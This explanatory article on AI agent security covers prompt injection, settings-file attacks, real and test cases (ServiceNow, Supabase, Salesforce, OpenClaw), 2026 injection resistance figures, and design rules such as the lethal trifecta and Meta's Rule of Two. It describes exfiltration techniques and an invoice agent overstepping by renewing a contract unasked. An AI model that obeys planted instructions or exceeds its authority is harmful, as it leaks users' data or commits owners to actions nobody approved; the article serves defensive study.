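# Security risks when AI agents act on the content and settings they read

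## What changes when software acts on what it reads?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. It searches the web, edits files, sends email or queries a database by calling tools, which are programs the model can request by name. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

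Agents bring a security risk that most ordinary programs lack, because the text an agent reads can change what it does next, and much of that text comes from strangers. The settings of the program around the model also create risk, since they can start other programs or grant permissions without any decision by the model. Not all of the resulting harm requires an attacker; a careless configuration, such as a network port left open, can be enough.

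### One event, step by step

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools and enforces the permissions. In Anthropic's coding product, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

Pirch and colleagues trace a harmless request through an agent like OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine. The user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

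1. The message reaches the harness through a gateway, which checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. A timer or another program can also set off the same process, with nobody at the keyboard.
2. The harness gathers the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive at this step. It combines standing instructions, chat history, stored memory (here, the user's location), descriptions of the available tools and the new message.
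3. The model processes the context and produces a request to call the weather tool for that location.
4. The harness parses the request, runs the tool and appends the forecast to the context.
5. The model receives the longer context and asks for the spreadsheet tool. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the harness sends the model a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight it should have. The roles, from most to least weight, are system, developer, user and assistant. After every tool call, the harness appends the result to the list and sends the whole list again. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a sentence that arrives with the third result is still in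 the context at the two-hundredth, unless the harness has since condensed the conversation into a summary. Even then the sentence may survive, since Pirch and colleagues warn that an agent can carry injected text into its long-term memory.

The gateway in the first step offers little help here because it checks who sent the message that started the work, not who wrote a web page that the agent opens four steps later.

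Before running a tool that the model requests, a harness can apply permissions, which are rules about what the agent may do. It can also show an approval prompt, which asks a person to confirm the action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists several modes. In Manual mode, the harness asks for approval before file edits and shell commands. In Auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky, so the user sees far fewer prompts. A sandbox is another control, which enforces limits on the files, programs and network an agent can reach. It may cover less than a user would guess. Bolin explains that Codex sandboxes only its built-in shell tool. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, must supply their own safeguards.

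### The same support ticket in two systems

Suppose a customer files a support ticket that includes a sentence asking any software that processes it to copy the contents of someone else's ticket into this one. An ordinary ticket database stores the sentence as text and displays it to authorized staff. The customer still cannot read the other ticket because their account lacks permission.

When an agent summarises tickets, the same sentence enters its context, and the agent may follow it as an instruction. AppOmni, a company that sells monitoring for such systems, tested this on ServiceNow, a widely used platform for workplace support requests. Its researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and put an instruction in a ticket's description field. When an administrator set an agent to work on that ticket, the agent called on a second, more capable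 agent. Together they read a confidential ticket and copied its contents to where the low-privileged user could see them. This happened with ServiceNow's own protection against such attacks switched on.

The theft was possible because these agents run by default with the privileges of the person who starts the task, not those of the person who wrote the text the agent reads. The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow said the system works as intended and updated its documentation to describe the risk more clearly. AppOmni, a vendor with a product to sell, ran its test in a setup it built itself. The test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often anyone uses it.

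The security firm General Analysis described a case similar to ServiceNow's involving Supabase, a database service for app developers. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains planted instructions. According to Willison (2025), the assistant connected through a service account exempt from row-level security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each user may see. The planted text could lead the assistant to fetch private data and write it into a field the attacker can see. Willison calls this an example of the "lethal trifecta", in which one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

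Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) accepts that data can leak this way but disputes how the problem was described. It says that no customer had reported such a leak and that the row-level rules stayed in force throughout. Data could leak even with the rules in force, because they exempted a trusted account and a stranger's text was directing what that account did.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can fix a conventional confused deputy, for instance by making it check on whose behalf a request is made. A language model can't reliably make that check, because it receives the request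 and the material it is working on as one text. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker could do whatever the agent's tools can do. For the ticket agent, that means asking what a hostile customer could do with an administrator's tools.

### Settings the harness executes and text the model interprets

The planted ticket works only if the model takes the sentence as an instruction. Other attacks on agents don't require this. Both kinds are often found in the same folder, and they need different defences.

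Claude Code has an example of each. A project can contain a settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, that lists commands Claude may run without asking the user. When the model requests a listed command, the harness applies the rule directly and skips the approval prompt. The rule doesn't depend on persuading the model, so a more careful model would not change it.

The same project can contain an instruction file named `CLAUDE.md`, in which developers write down conventions, such as how to name files or which tests to run. The harness loads it into the context at the start of a session, and the model usually follows it. But the file can't enforce its instructions, so a line that forbids the agent to touch a certain directory is only a request. Pirch and colleagues make this point about the Markdown files that shape OpenClaw-type agents. They explain that only the model applies the security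 advice in those files, so text that arrives later can override it.

An attacker who uses a settings file has to put a file with the right name and format where the harness will load it, but the file then works every time. Attacking through text that the model interprets only requires getting words into the context, through a ticket, a web page or a tool's output. Whether the model follows those words depends on the model, the surrounding text and the task, so how often it does has to be measured. A harness can refuse to load settings from an untrusted folder, whatever the file contains. For interpreted text, the developer can train the model to be warier or limit what it can do once misled.

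Some packages contain both text for the model to interpret and code for the computer to run. A skill, as these products use the term, is mainly a description of how to do a task with the available tools. Pirch and colleagues stress that an agent does not execute a skill as it would a program, and that the same skill can produce different tool calls on different occasions. But a skill can also include programs, which arrive on the user's machine when the skill is installed.

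One mechanism can also lead to another. If an agent has permission to edit its own settings file, planted text may cause it to loosen the settings, and the looser settings then apply without further persuasion.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" became popular in September 2022 as the general name for attacks through interpreted text. Riley Goodside had just posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, was told to translate a passage and instead followed an instruction inside it. Willison (2022) proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He thought the weakness mattered because developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a user's input into a single string. In May 2022 a Twitter user had already written of a "prompt-injection attack", though Willison came to the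 phrase independently, and the security company Preamble had already reported the weakness to OpenAI as command injection.

Those first cases were direct, meaning the attacker typed the injected text into the system. Within days, a recruitment startup provided a public example by releasing a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users found they could make it post almost anything, including threats, and reveal its hidden instructions. This embarrassed the company, but the bot could do little except post, and its attackers were the same people it was answering.

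In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker outside the conversation plants instructions in content that a model is likely to retrieve while it works for someone else. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text on the page affected the model even when human readers couldn't see it. They also attacked code-completion tools and their own test applications built on GPT-4.

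A victim of indirect prompt injection may simply ask for a summary or a search, and the system fetches the attacker's text while carrying out the request. The attacker needs no account on the system. Greshake and colleagues described how an attacker could publish the text on a page and promote the page in search results, email it to someone whose mail a model processes, or hide it in an image. A short injection could also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They also foresaw worms that might spread when an email assistant reads a message containing planted text and sends that text on to another mailbox.

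Parts of this were forecasts, since few products in early 2023 could read private mail and send it without a person involved. Developers have since built the kind of product the paper described. The paper's evidence consists of demonstrations, with little on how reliably each attack works. Its central observation, that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions", applies to every tool result in the loop above.

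### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, a much older weakness. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A careless web programmer builds a command by pasting whatever a visitor typed, such as a username, between two quotation marks. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the username early, and the database then treats the rest of the input as part of the command. The visitor may be able to copy or delete the entire database through a login form.

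The remedy is the parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately, so the database can treat whatever the visitor types only as a value. This works because SQL has a fixed grammar, which lets the programmer determine the function of every character in a command beforehand. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led developers to adopt better practices and safer defaults.

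Document macros raised a related problem. A macro is a small program inside a document, and for years opening the wrong attachment could run one. Office software can identify and block macros because they are written in a programming language and stored in their own part of the file. Later defaults block them in many files from the internet. Similarly, an agent's harness can recognise a settings file by its name and format and ask for approval before applying it, so the remedy for macros still works for the settings half of the problem.

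Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping data separate from instructions, but this approach fails for text that a language model interprets. In 2022 Willison hoped for a model with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered one, and that injections placed in its data field still succeeded. Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. By April 2023 he considered a true equivalent of the parameterised query "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

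David C's explanation is that a model turns all its input into one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text, and predicts the next one. This process has no equivalent of a database's distinction between commands and values. Developers can label the untrusted parts, or train the model to give them less weight, as the roles in Codex are meant to do. These measures make an injection less likely to succeed, but the model can still follow instructions in the untrusted text.

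None of this is a proof. David C writes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and security companies, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. The conjecture is based on the many defences that attackers have already evaded.

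The position paper also identifies a problem that better labels would not solve. Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the installation steps in a project's documentation. A database doesn't have this problem with usernames, because it never needs to run one as a command. A customer's refund request in a support ticket is only content to an agent that writes summaries, but an agent that handles refunds must treat the same request as a task. Whether the agent should act depends on who wrote the request, what that person is entitled to and what the agent's user wanted done, which can't be determined from the grammar of the request.

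## How reliably do models ignore instructions planted in content?

In tests from 2026, the most resistant models ignored more than 99% of planted instructions on a single attempt. No developer has brought the success rate of these attacks to zero in every setting, and the rate rises when attackers can try repeatedly or adapt to the defence. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows who attacked, how many tries they had and whether other checks were running alongside the model.

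### Training a model to rank text by authority

A language model can't enforce a boundary between data and instructions, because the label that marks a web page as tool output is only a few more tokens in the same sequence as the page. A computer processor can enforce one by marking a region of memory as data and blocking anything stored there from running.

Developers therefore train models to treat the labels as ranks, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. The operator's text ranks highest, then the user's, then tool results. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described one way to do this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They generated conversations in which lower-ranked text either fitted the higher-ranked instructions or conflicted with them. They trained the model to follow the text that fitted and to answer as if it had never seen the text that conflicted. They treated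 any instruction in a web page or tool result as a conflict.

Newer training methods add an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one, a language model that learns through self-play to find injections that work. OpenAI then trains its other models to resist those injections.

This training gives the model a strong tendency to ignore planted instructions, but nothing enforces it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the protection from an instruction hierarchy "probabilistic at best". The hierarchy also ranks text by how it arrived rather than who wrote it, so if a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, an instruction planted in that email has the user's authority. Developers have to leave the model some discretion because users want it to follow some of the instructions it finds.

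Models seem to handle open conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions better than instructions planted in content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for attacks typed directly into the chat and a higher one for attacks that came through tools and outside content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this later model resisted users' attempts to override the system's or developer's instructions 99.99% of the time, and instructions planted in third-party content 99.79% of the time. The model did much worse in an outside test described below.

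### What the 2026 system cards measured

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, was the standard test for a time. It gives agents 97 everyday tasks, such as handling email or making bank transfers, and plants instructions in the results of their tool calls. Researchers still use it for small models, but developers now test the leading models with larger collections of attacks written by people and with automated attackers that revise their attempts.

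Many of the human-written attacks come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to attack AI agents and tests new models against the entries. TechFeed, a Japanese news digest, reports that Gray Swan built its current benchmark for indirect injection with Anthropic and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. That benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had little room left to improve. OpenAI also dropped two of its own injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

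Developers publish such results in a system card, a report on a model's tests released with the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the comparison from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July. An attack on Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of succeeding on a single attempt and a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

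OpenAI published its own Gray Swan results with Astra in September. Attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% against Sol. Sol's figure in Anthropic's card was 20.0%. The gap may be due to the companies' different selections of attacks. OpenAI used 1,810, and Anthropic used 1,130, according to TechFeed. Because the two companies' results for Sol differ, Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. The attacks in OpenAI's set also came from competitions held by April, months before Astra's release, so competitors could not have adapted them to Astra.

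In OpenAI's internal test, which does use an automated attacker, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. But OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of attacker, so the result shows that the training worked against those attacks, though it is weaker evidence that Astra would resist unfamiliar ones.

Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), according to the card's summary. Resistance can be uneven within one product line. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, largely matched the company's bigger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, mostly without the extra safeguards that run in production. It did worse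 than the bigger models on the Gray Swan benchmark, mainly in tasks where the agent operates a graphical screen.

Safeguards here are additional checks around the model, such as a classifier that scans incoming content for injections. Adding them can change a test result more than moving to a new generation of model does. The table gives three tests in which Anthropic measured its models both with and without safeguards.

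| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, web browser | Share of attacks that succeeded; adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser | Share of attempts that succeeded | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic, which credits the low rate to safeguards it had improved since first releasing its browser extension. With the older safeguards, the rate was 7.6%, hardly better than with none. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card. The same card shows no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, so a buyer who saw only that result would have badly misjudged the risk in the graphical environment.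 VentureBeat took the Opus 4.8 figures from the May 2026 card, and they are for the model with extended reasoning switched on.

The rows don't form a trend. Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Opus 4.5 in a browser, but the later test was probably harder. Within the May card, the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

### How repeated attempts change a low rate

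Suppose that one attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent, so the result of one tells us nothing about the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which leaves

1 − (1 − p)^n

as the chance of at least one success. At p = 1%, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers that to roughly 10%, but an attacker who can make a thousand attempts is back at 63%. Where an attempt costs no more than an email, a thousand is not many.

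The published figures allow a check on the formula, because several tests give the rate for one attempt as well as for many.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
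| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The Opus 4.5 measurements appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. (That the measured 63% equals the figure in the worked example is a coincidence.)

Attackers did worse than the formula predicts in every row, and the gap is much wider at 100 or 200 attempts than at 10 or 15. This is probably because p is an average over very different situations. If an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99, the average success rate for one attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has still succeeded in only one, so the rate is still 1%, while the formula predicts 63%.

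A low average attack success rate is only partly good news for the defender, because it can hide a task or screen on which the model follows planted instructions nearly every time. An attacker who finds one doesn't need to try repeatedly.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal improves the next attempt, so p rises as the attack goes on. If thousands of people run the same model in the same harness, an attack that works on one of them will probably work on many others. A 1% success rate might then mean that one attack in a hundred works on nearly everybody, rather than that each attack works on one person in a hundred. But a defender who notices the early attempts can block the sender and prevent further ones.

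### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The strongest evidence that low reported attack success rates can be misleading comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against injection and against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk a model out of its own rules. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence and put substantial resources into improving them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

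The original evaluations had mostly tested a fixed set of attacks that existed before the defence did. A defence can stop all of those and still have a weakness that nobody has looked for yet, so a near-zero success rate for old attacks is poor evidence about new ones. The study doesn't show that a 2026 model would fail as often, since the developers of those models now train and test against adaptive attackers themselves. It also doesn't show that an ordinary criminal would match the effort of a well-equipped research team.

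Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They attacked the same small model with two automated tools, then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282. New attacks succeeded in up to 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and in up to 11 against the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested. The researchers suspect that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the thousands of examples had little variety. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the team chose them because simple attacks had already worked on them.

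The researchers then built a training method that rewards the attacking tool for finding new kinds of attack. On AgentDojo, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against the resulting models less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who revised their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The hardened model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, 64.95% against 61.86%. This matters because a model can also resist injection by failing to do its work. When the team paired the original model with PromptGuard, a detector that discards suspicious documents, slightly more attacks failed, but the agent finished only 16.19% of the user's tasks under attack.

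A case from August 2026 shows how fixed and adaptive tests of a deployed product can give different results. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's Auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful injections. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

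Zero successes in 72 scenarios is consistent with the attacks working in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. But that margin can't explain Rehberger's result, because his attack contained no harmful instruction for the model to recognise and ignore. A model could ignore the planted commands in every test and still be vulnerable to an attack like his.

### Can training make the problem manageable?

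Fast recent progress gives some reason to expect that training will bring injection under control. The Gray Swan attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July, and by about two thirds between Sol and Astra. OpenAI argues in its account of GPT-Red that human testers can't keep pace with more capable models but automated attackers can, because they improve along with the models they attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws the most hopeful conclusion, based on a test in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. By the same calculation as for the 72 scenarios, that result is compatible with attackers succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios.

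By contrast, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in a December 2025 post by David C that prompt injection may never be fully removed. OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports this view with the history of image recognition. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist deliberately altered pictures, but attackers repeatedly got past defences built into the models. According to the paper, the same has happened with language models so far, and attackers have not needed much extra effort.

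These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a rate can keep falling without ever reaching zero. The paper even lists Gray Swan, whose benchmark supplies much of the evidence for progress, among its authors' affiliations. The disagreement is over whether a low rate is good enough, which depends on what the agent can do and how often it meets an attack. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, an agent that encounters 10,000 planted instructions in a year would obey about 20 of them. The owner might accept that if the agent only summarises newspaper articles, but 20 is far too many for an agent that can send payments. The owner would then need limits outside the model that hold even when the model obeys a planted instruction.

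The evidence so far suggests that training models to resist injection is worth the effort, but that injection cannot be eliminated. Another low attack success rate would not be enough to show that injection had been eliminated, because any test covers only the attacks its designers thought to include. The security vendor PromptArmor claims that its benchmark of long office tasks, *FrontierBreach*, produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider and is the only known benchmark with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The claim about Carbon is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's figures, which show attackers succeeding against it 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

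Those figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in late 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, gives 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is at the other end, at 94.3%. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and such models generally did worse in the tracker. An organisation that builds its agent on a model like that benefits little from progress at the leading laboratories, so the agent remains vulnerable unless the organisation adds its own protections.

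## Who can attack an agent, through what, and what must they control?

An organisation that adds its own protections has to know whom it is protecting against. Attack success rates measure what a model does once hostile text has reached it, but not who can get text there or how much damage would follow.

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how, and with what result. For an agent, it needs four parts: the attacker's starting position, the channel from there to the agent, the agent's authority, and the harm that authority makes possible. In the ServiceNow test, the attacker started with an account that could file tickets, the channel was a ticket's description field, the agent had an administrator's authority, and the harm was the disclosure of a confidential ticket.

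Authority is what owners most easily misjudge about an agent. OpenAI's guide for corporate security teams, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), distinguishes everything an agent can reach from the worst thing it can complete before someone else has to decide. Suppose an agent summarises customer cases and drafts email replies, and a person approves each reply. The agent can't send an email alone, but it has already read the sensitive records, and the approval step covers only email. If the agent can also open web pages, it may leak the records that way.

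### Where attackers start

| Attacker | What they must control | What they need not break | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who can publish a page or send an email | Text that the agent will read | The user's account or the agent's software | Interpreted text |
| Low-privileged insider | A field in a record that a more privileged agent processes | The access rules on other people's records | Interpreted text |
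| Contributor to a code repository | An issue, a proposed change or a project file | The developer's machine | Interpreted text or settings |
| Publisher of tools or skills | A package or service that users choose to connect | The user's defences against unwanted software | Interpreted text or code |
| Another agent, or whoever controls it | Messages that the receiving agent accepts | The receiving agent's login | Interpreted text |
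| Ordinary user of a shared assistant | Their own requests | The login, since they have one | Interpreted text or a flaw in a tool |
| Someone who can reach the agent over the network | A connection to its control interface | The model's resistance to injection | Settings or direct commands |

Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a stranger needs only the user's email address to write to an agent that reads the inbox. The sender can't choose when the agent will open the message or what the user will have asked for, but can send many versions. To steal data, the attacker also needs somewhere to receive it. In a 2025 attack on Salesforce's agent, which Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, researchers from Noma Security put their text in a web form for prospective customers. They collected the results through a domain that was still on Salesforce's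 list of trusted addresses but had expired, so they were able to register it.

Contributors to a repository can plant settings for the harness as well as text for the model. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug in a repository that contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test.

An attacker can publish a hostile skill or tool that victims install themselves. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attack methods, describes a demonstration in which researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill for OpenClaw and shared it on a public registry. An agent that used the skill could be made to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. According to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the publisher of a connected tool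 can both run hostile code through it and use its output to put text into the model's context.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, tested what an ordinary user can do to an investment assistant it built from three agents. Customers could talk only to the coordinating agent, but they could obtain the other two agents' private instructions by asking it to forward their messages. So an attack can reach an agent through another agent that has not been compromised and is only passing on what somebody told it.

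Another of Unit 42's attacks did not require deceiving the model. The user asked for a summary of a "news" page whose address was on the company's private network, and the web-reading tool fetched it because the tool had unrestricted network access. Unit 42 built the application it attacked, so the results are weak evidence of how common such flaws are. But the attacks worked in two agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, which supports Unit 42's view that the weakness came from the design and the tools.

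Network attackers may not need to persuade the agent either. In January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the internet, according to MITRE. The researcher could read credentials for connected services from the configuration file. The researcher also used the chat interface to run the agent's skills and gain full control of the container, the isolated environment where the agent ran.

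Keeping the interface off the public internet doesn't necessarily exclude outsiders. MITRE also describes an attack that began when an OpenClaw user clicked a link to a malicious page. The agent's gateway was reachable only from the user's own computer, but the page connected to it through the browser running there. The attacker could then change the configuration, switch off the confirmation prompts and run commands outside the sandbox.

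### Testing the lethal trifecta

Willison's lethal trifecta describes the conditions for one kind of harm, data theft. If an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has an outbound channel, an attacker can steal the data by getting the model to follow text planted in that content. This theft fails if any of the three is missing.

If an agent can read a user's whole mailbox, process new mail from anyone and send messages, an attacker can send it a spam email telling it to collect private correspondence and forward it to the sender. The attack needs only those three abilities and a model that obeys the email.

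The owner could keep untrusted content such as spam out of the context by letting the agent process mail only from approved senders. An attacker may still take over an approved sender's account, or a colleague may forward the hostile message. Even without an attack, the agent can send the wrong file to the wrong person.

If the agent runs with an empty mailbox and no access to the user's accounts, an attacker who plants an instruction has no private data to steal. But if the agent can still send email, the attacker can have it send spam or phishing messages to addresses they choose.

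The third option is to block outbound messages, or restrict them to approved recipients. The correspondence now has no way out by email, but more harm remains here than in the other two cases:

- The agent may be able to delete the mailbox, which destroys data without moving it anywhere.
- An agent that maintains supplier records could replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The company's next routine payment would then go to the attacker, with no private data having left.
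- If the agent has long-term memory, planted text may enter it and affect later tasks. MITRE calls this *AI Agent Context Poisoning* and treats it as a way to change an agent's behaviour persistently.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began rolling out to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, removes this third part by limiting outbound network requests. Willison likes it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page could still affect the answer.

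The trifecta is therefore a good test for data theft, but it doesn't cover other risks. Willison acknowledged this limit in *Prompt injection* in November 2025, writing that agents with tools face "even nastier risks".

Even for theft, an owner can easily assume wrongly that a part the attack needs is missing. Claude's web-fetching tool, for example, could open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, which stopped planted text from making the model put stolen data into a new address. But it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison reports that Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and the model spelled out the user's name by following them. Paul also extracted the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

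The word "externally" can also mislead. In the ServiceNow and Supabase cases, the data never had to leave the system, because the agent could write it where the attacker was allowed to read. An outbound channel is better understood as any place the agent can write or send a request to and the attacker can observe.

The trifecta also doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed. In 2025 Willison thought there was a "very good chance" that a model would obey a planted request to send out private data, and the best models of 2026 obey such requests much less often. But when a model in an agent with the trifecta does obey, nothing else stops the attacker from getting the data.

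### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to other kinds of damage. It defines three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of Meta's three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously and must be supervised by a person or some other reliable check. "Change state" means altering, for example, a file, a record or an account. An email agent that can delete messages but not send them therefore has all three of Meta's properties, even though it lacks one part of the trifecta.

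Meta describes three hypothetical designs. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the user's private details, so it asks for confirmation before it books anything. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, so it runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions. An internal coding agent can change live company systems, so Meta would filter its inputs by who wrote them.

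Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

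The reply saves the rule but makes it depend more on how B is defined. Someone has to decide which systems matter before counting how many of the properties an agent has. A team that thinks only of secrets will decide that an agent that can post from a company's public account lacks B, because it holds no secrets, even though a false announcement could be expensive.

Memory is harder to handle because Meta applies its limit to each session. An agent could read a hostile page on Monday and save part of it to memory, then load that memory on Tuesday in a new session with no web access while working on live systems. Each session seems to have only two properties, but the hostile text has reached an agent that can do damage. The owner can close this gap by counting memory as untrusted input whenever an earlier session read untrusted text. OpenClaw made that difficult. MITRE found that it stored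 web content, user commands and skill output in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each.

A similar gap can occur within one session. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then read internal systems if it permanently disables outside communication before the switch. But the web page remains in the agent's context, so an agent that can still edit the internal systems has all three properties. The switch must therefore also remove its ability to make changes.

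The exception for supervised agents depends on how well people supervise them. Meta warns that users may confirm a prompt blindly. Willison cites a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a clearly dangerous command in place of one approval prompt, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used the study to argue for its Auto mode. But if the refusal rate is anywhere near 13.6%, human approval is a poor substitute for removing one of the three properties.

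### When there is no attacker

The internal coding agent satisfies the Rule of Two because it reads only trusted material. But it can also alter the systems the company runs on, so getting it wrong is more dangerous than with most agents. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

OpenAI describes how an agent that processes invoices could make such a mistake. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It can't finish its work without the service, so it tries to renew the subscription. The vendor is approved and the price is within the payment limit, but renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

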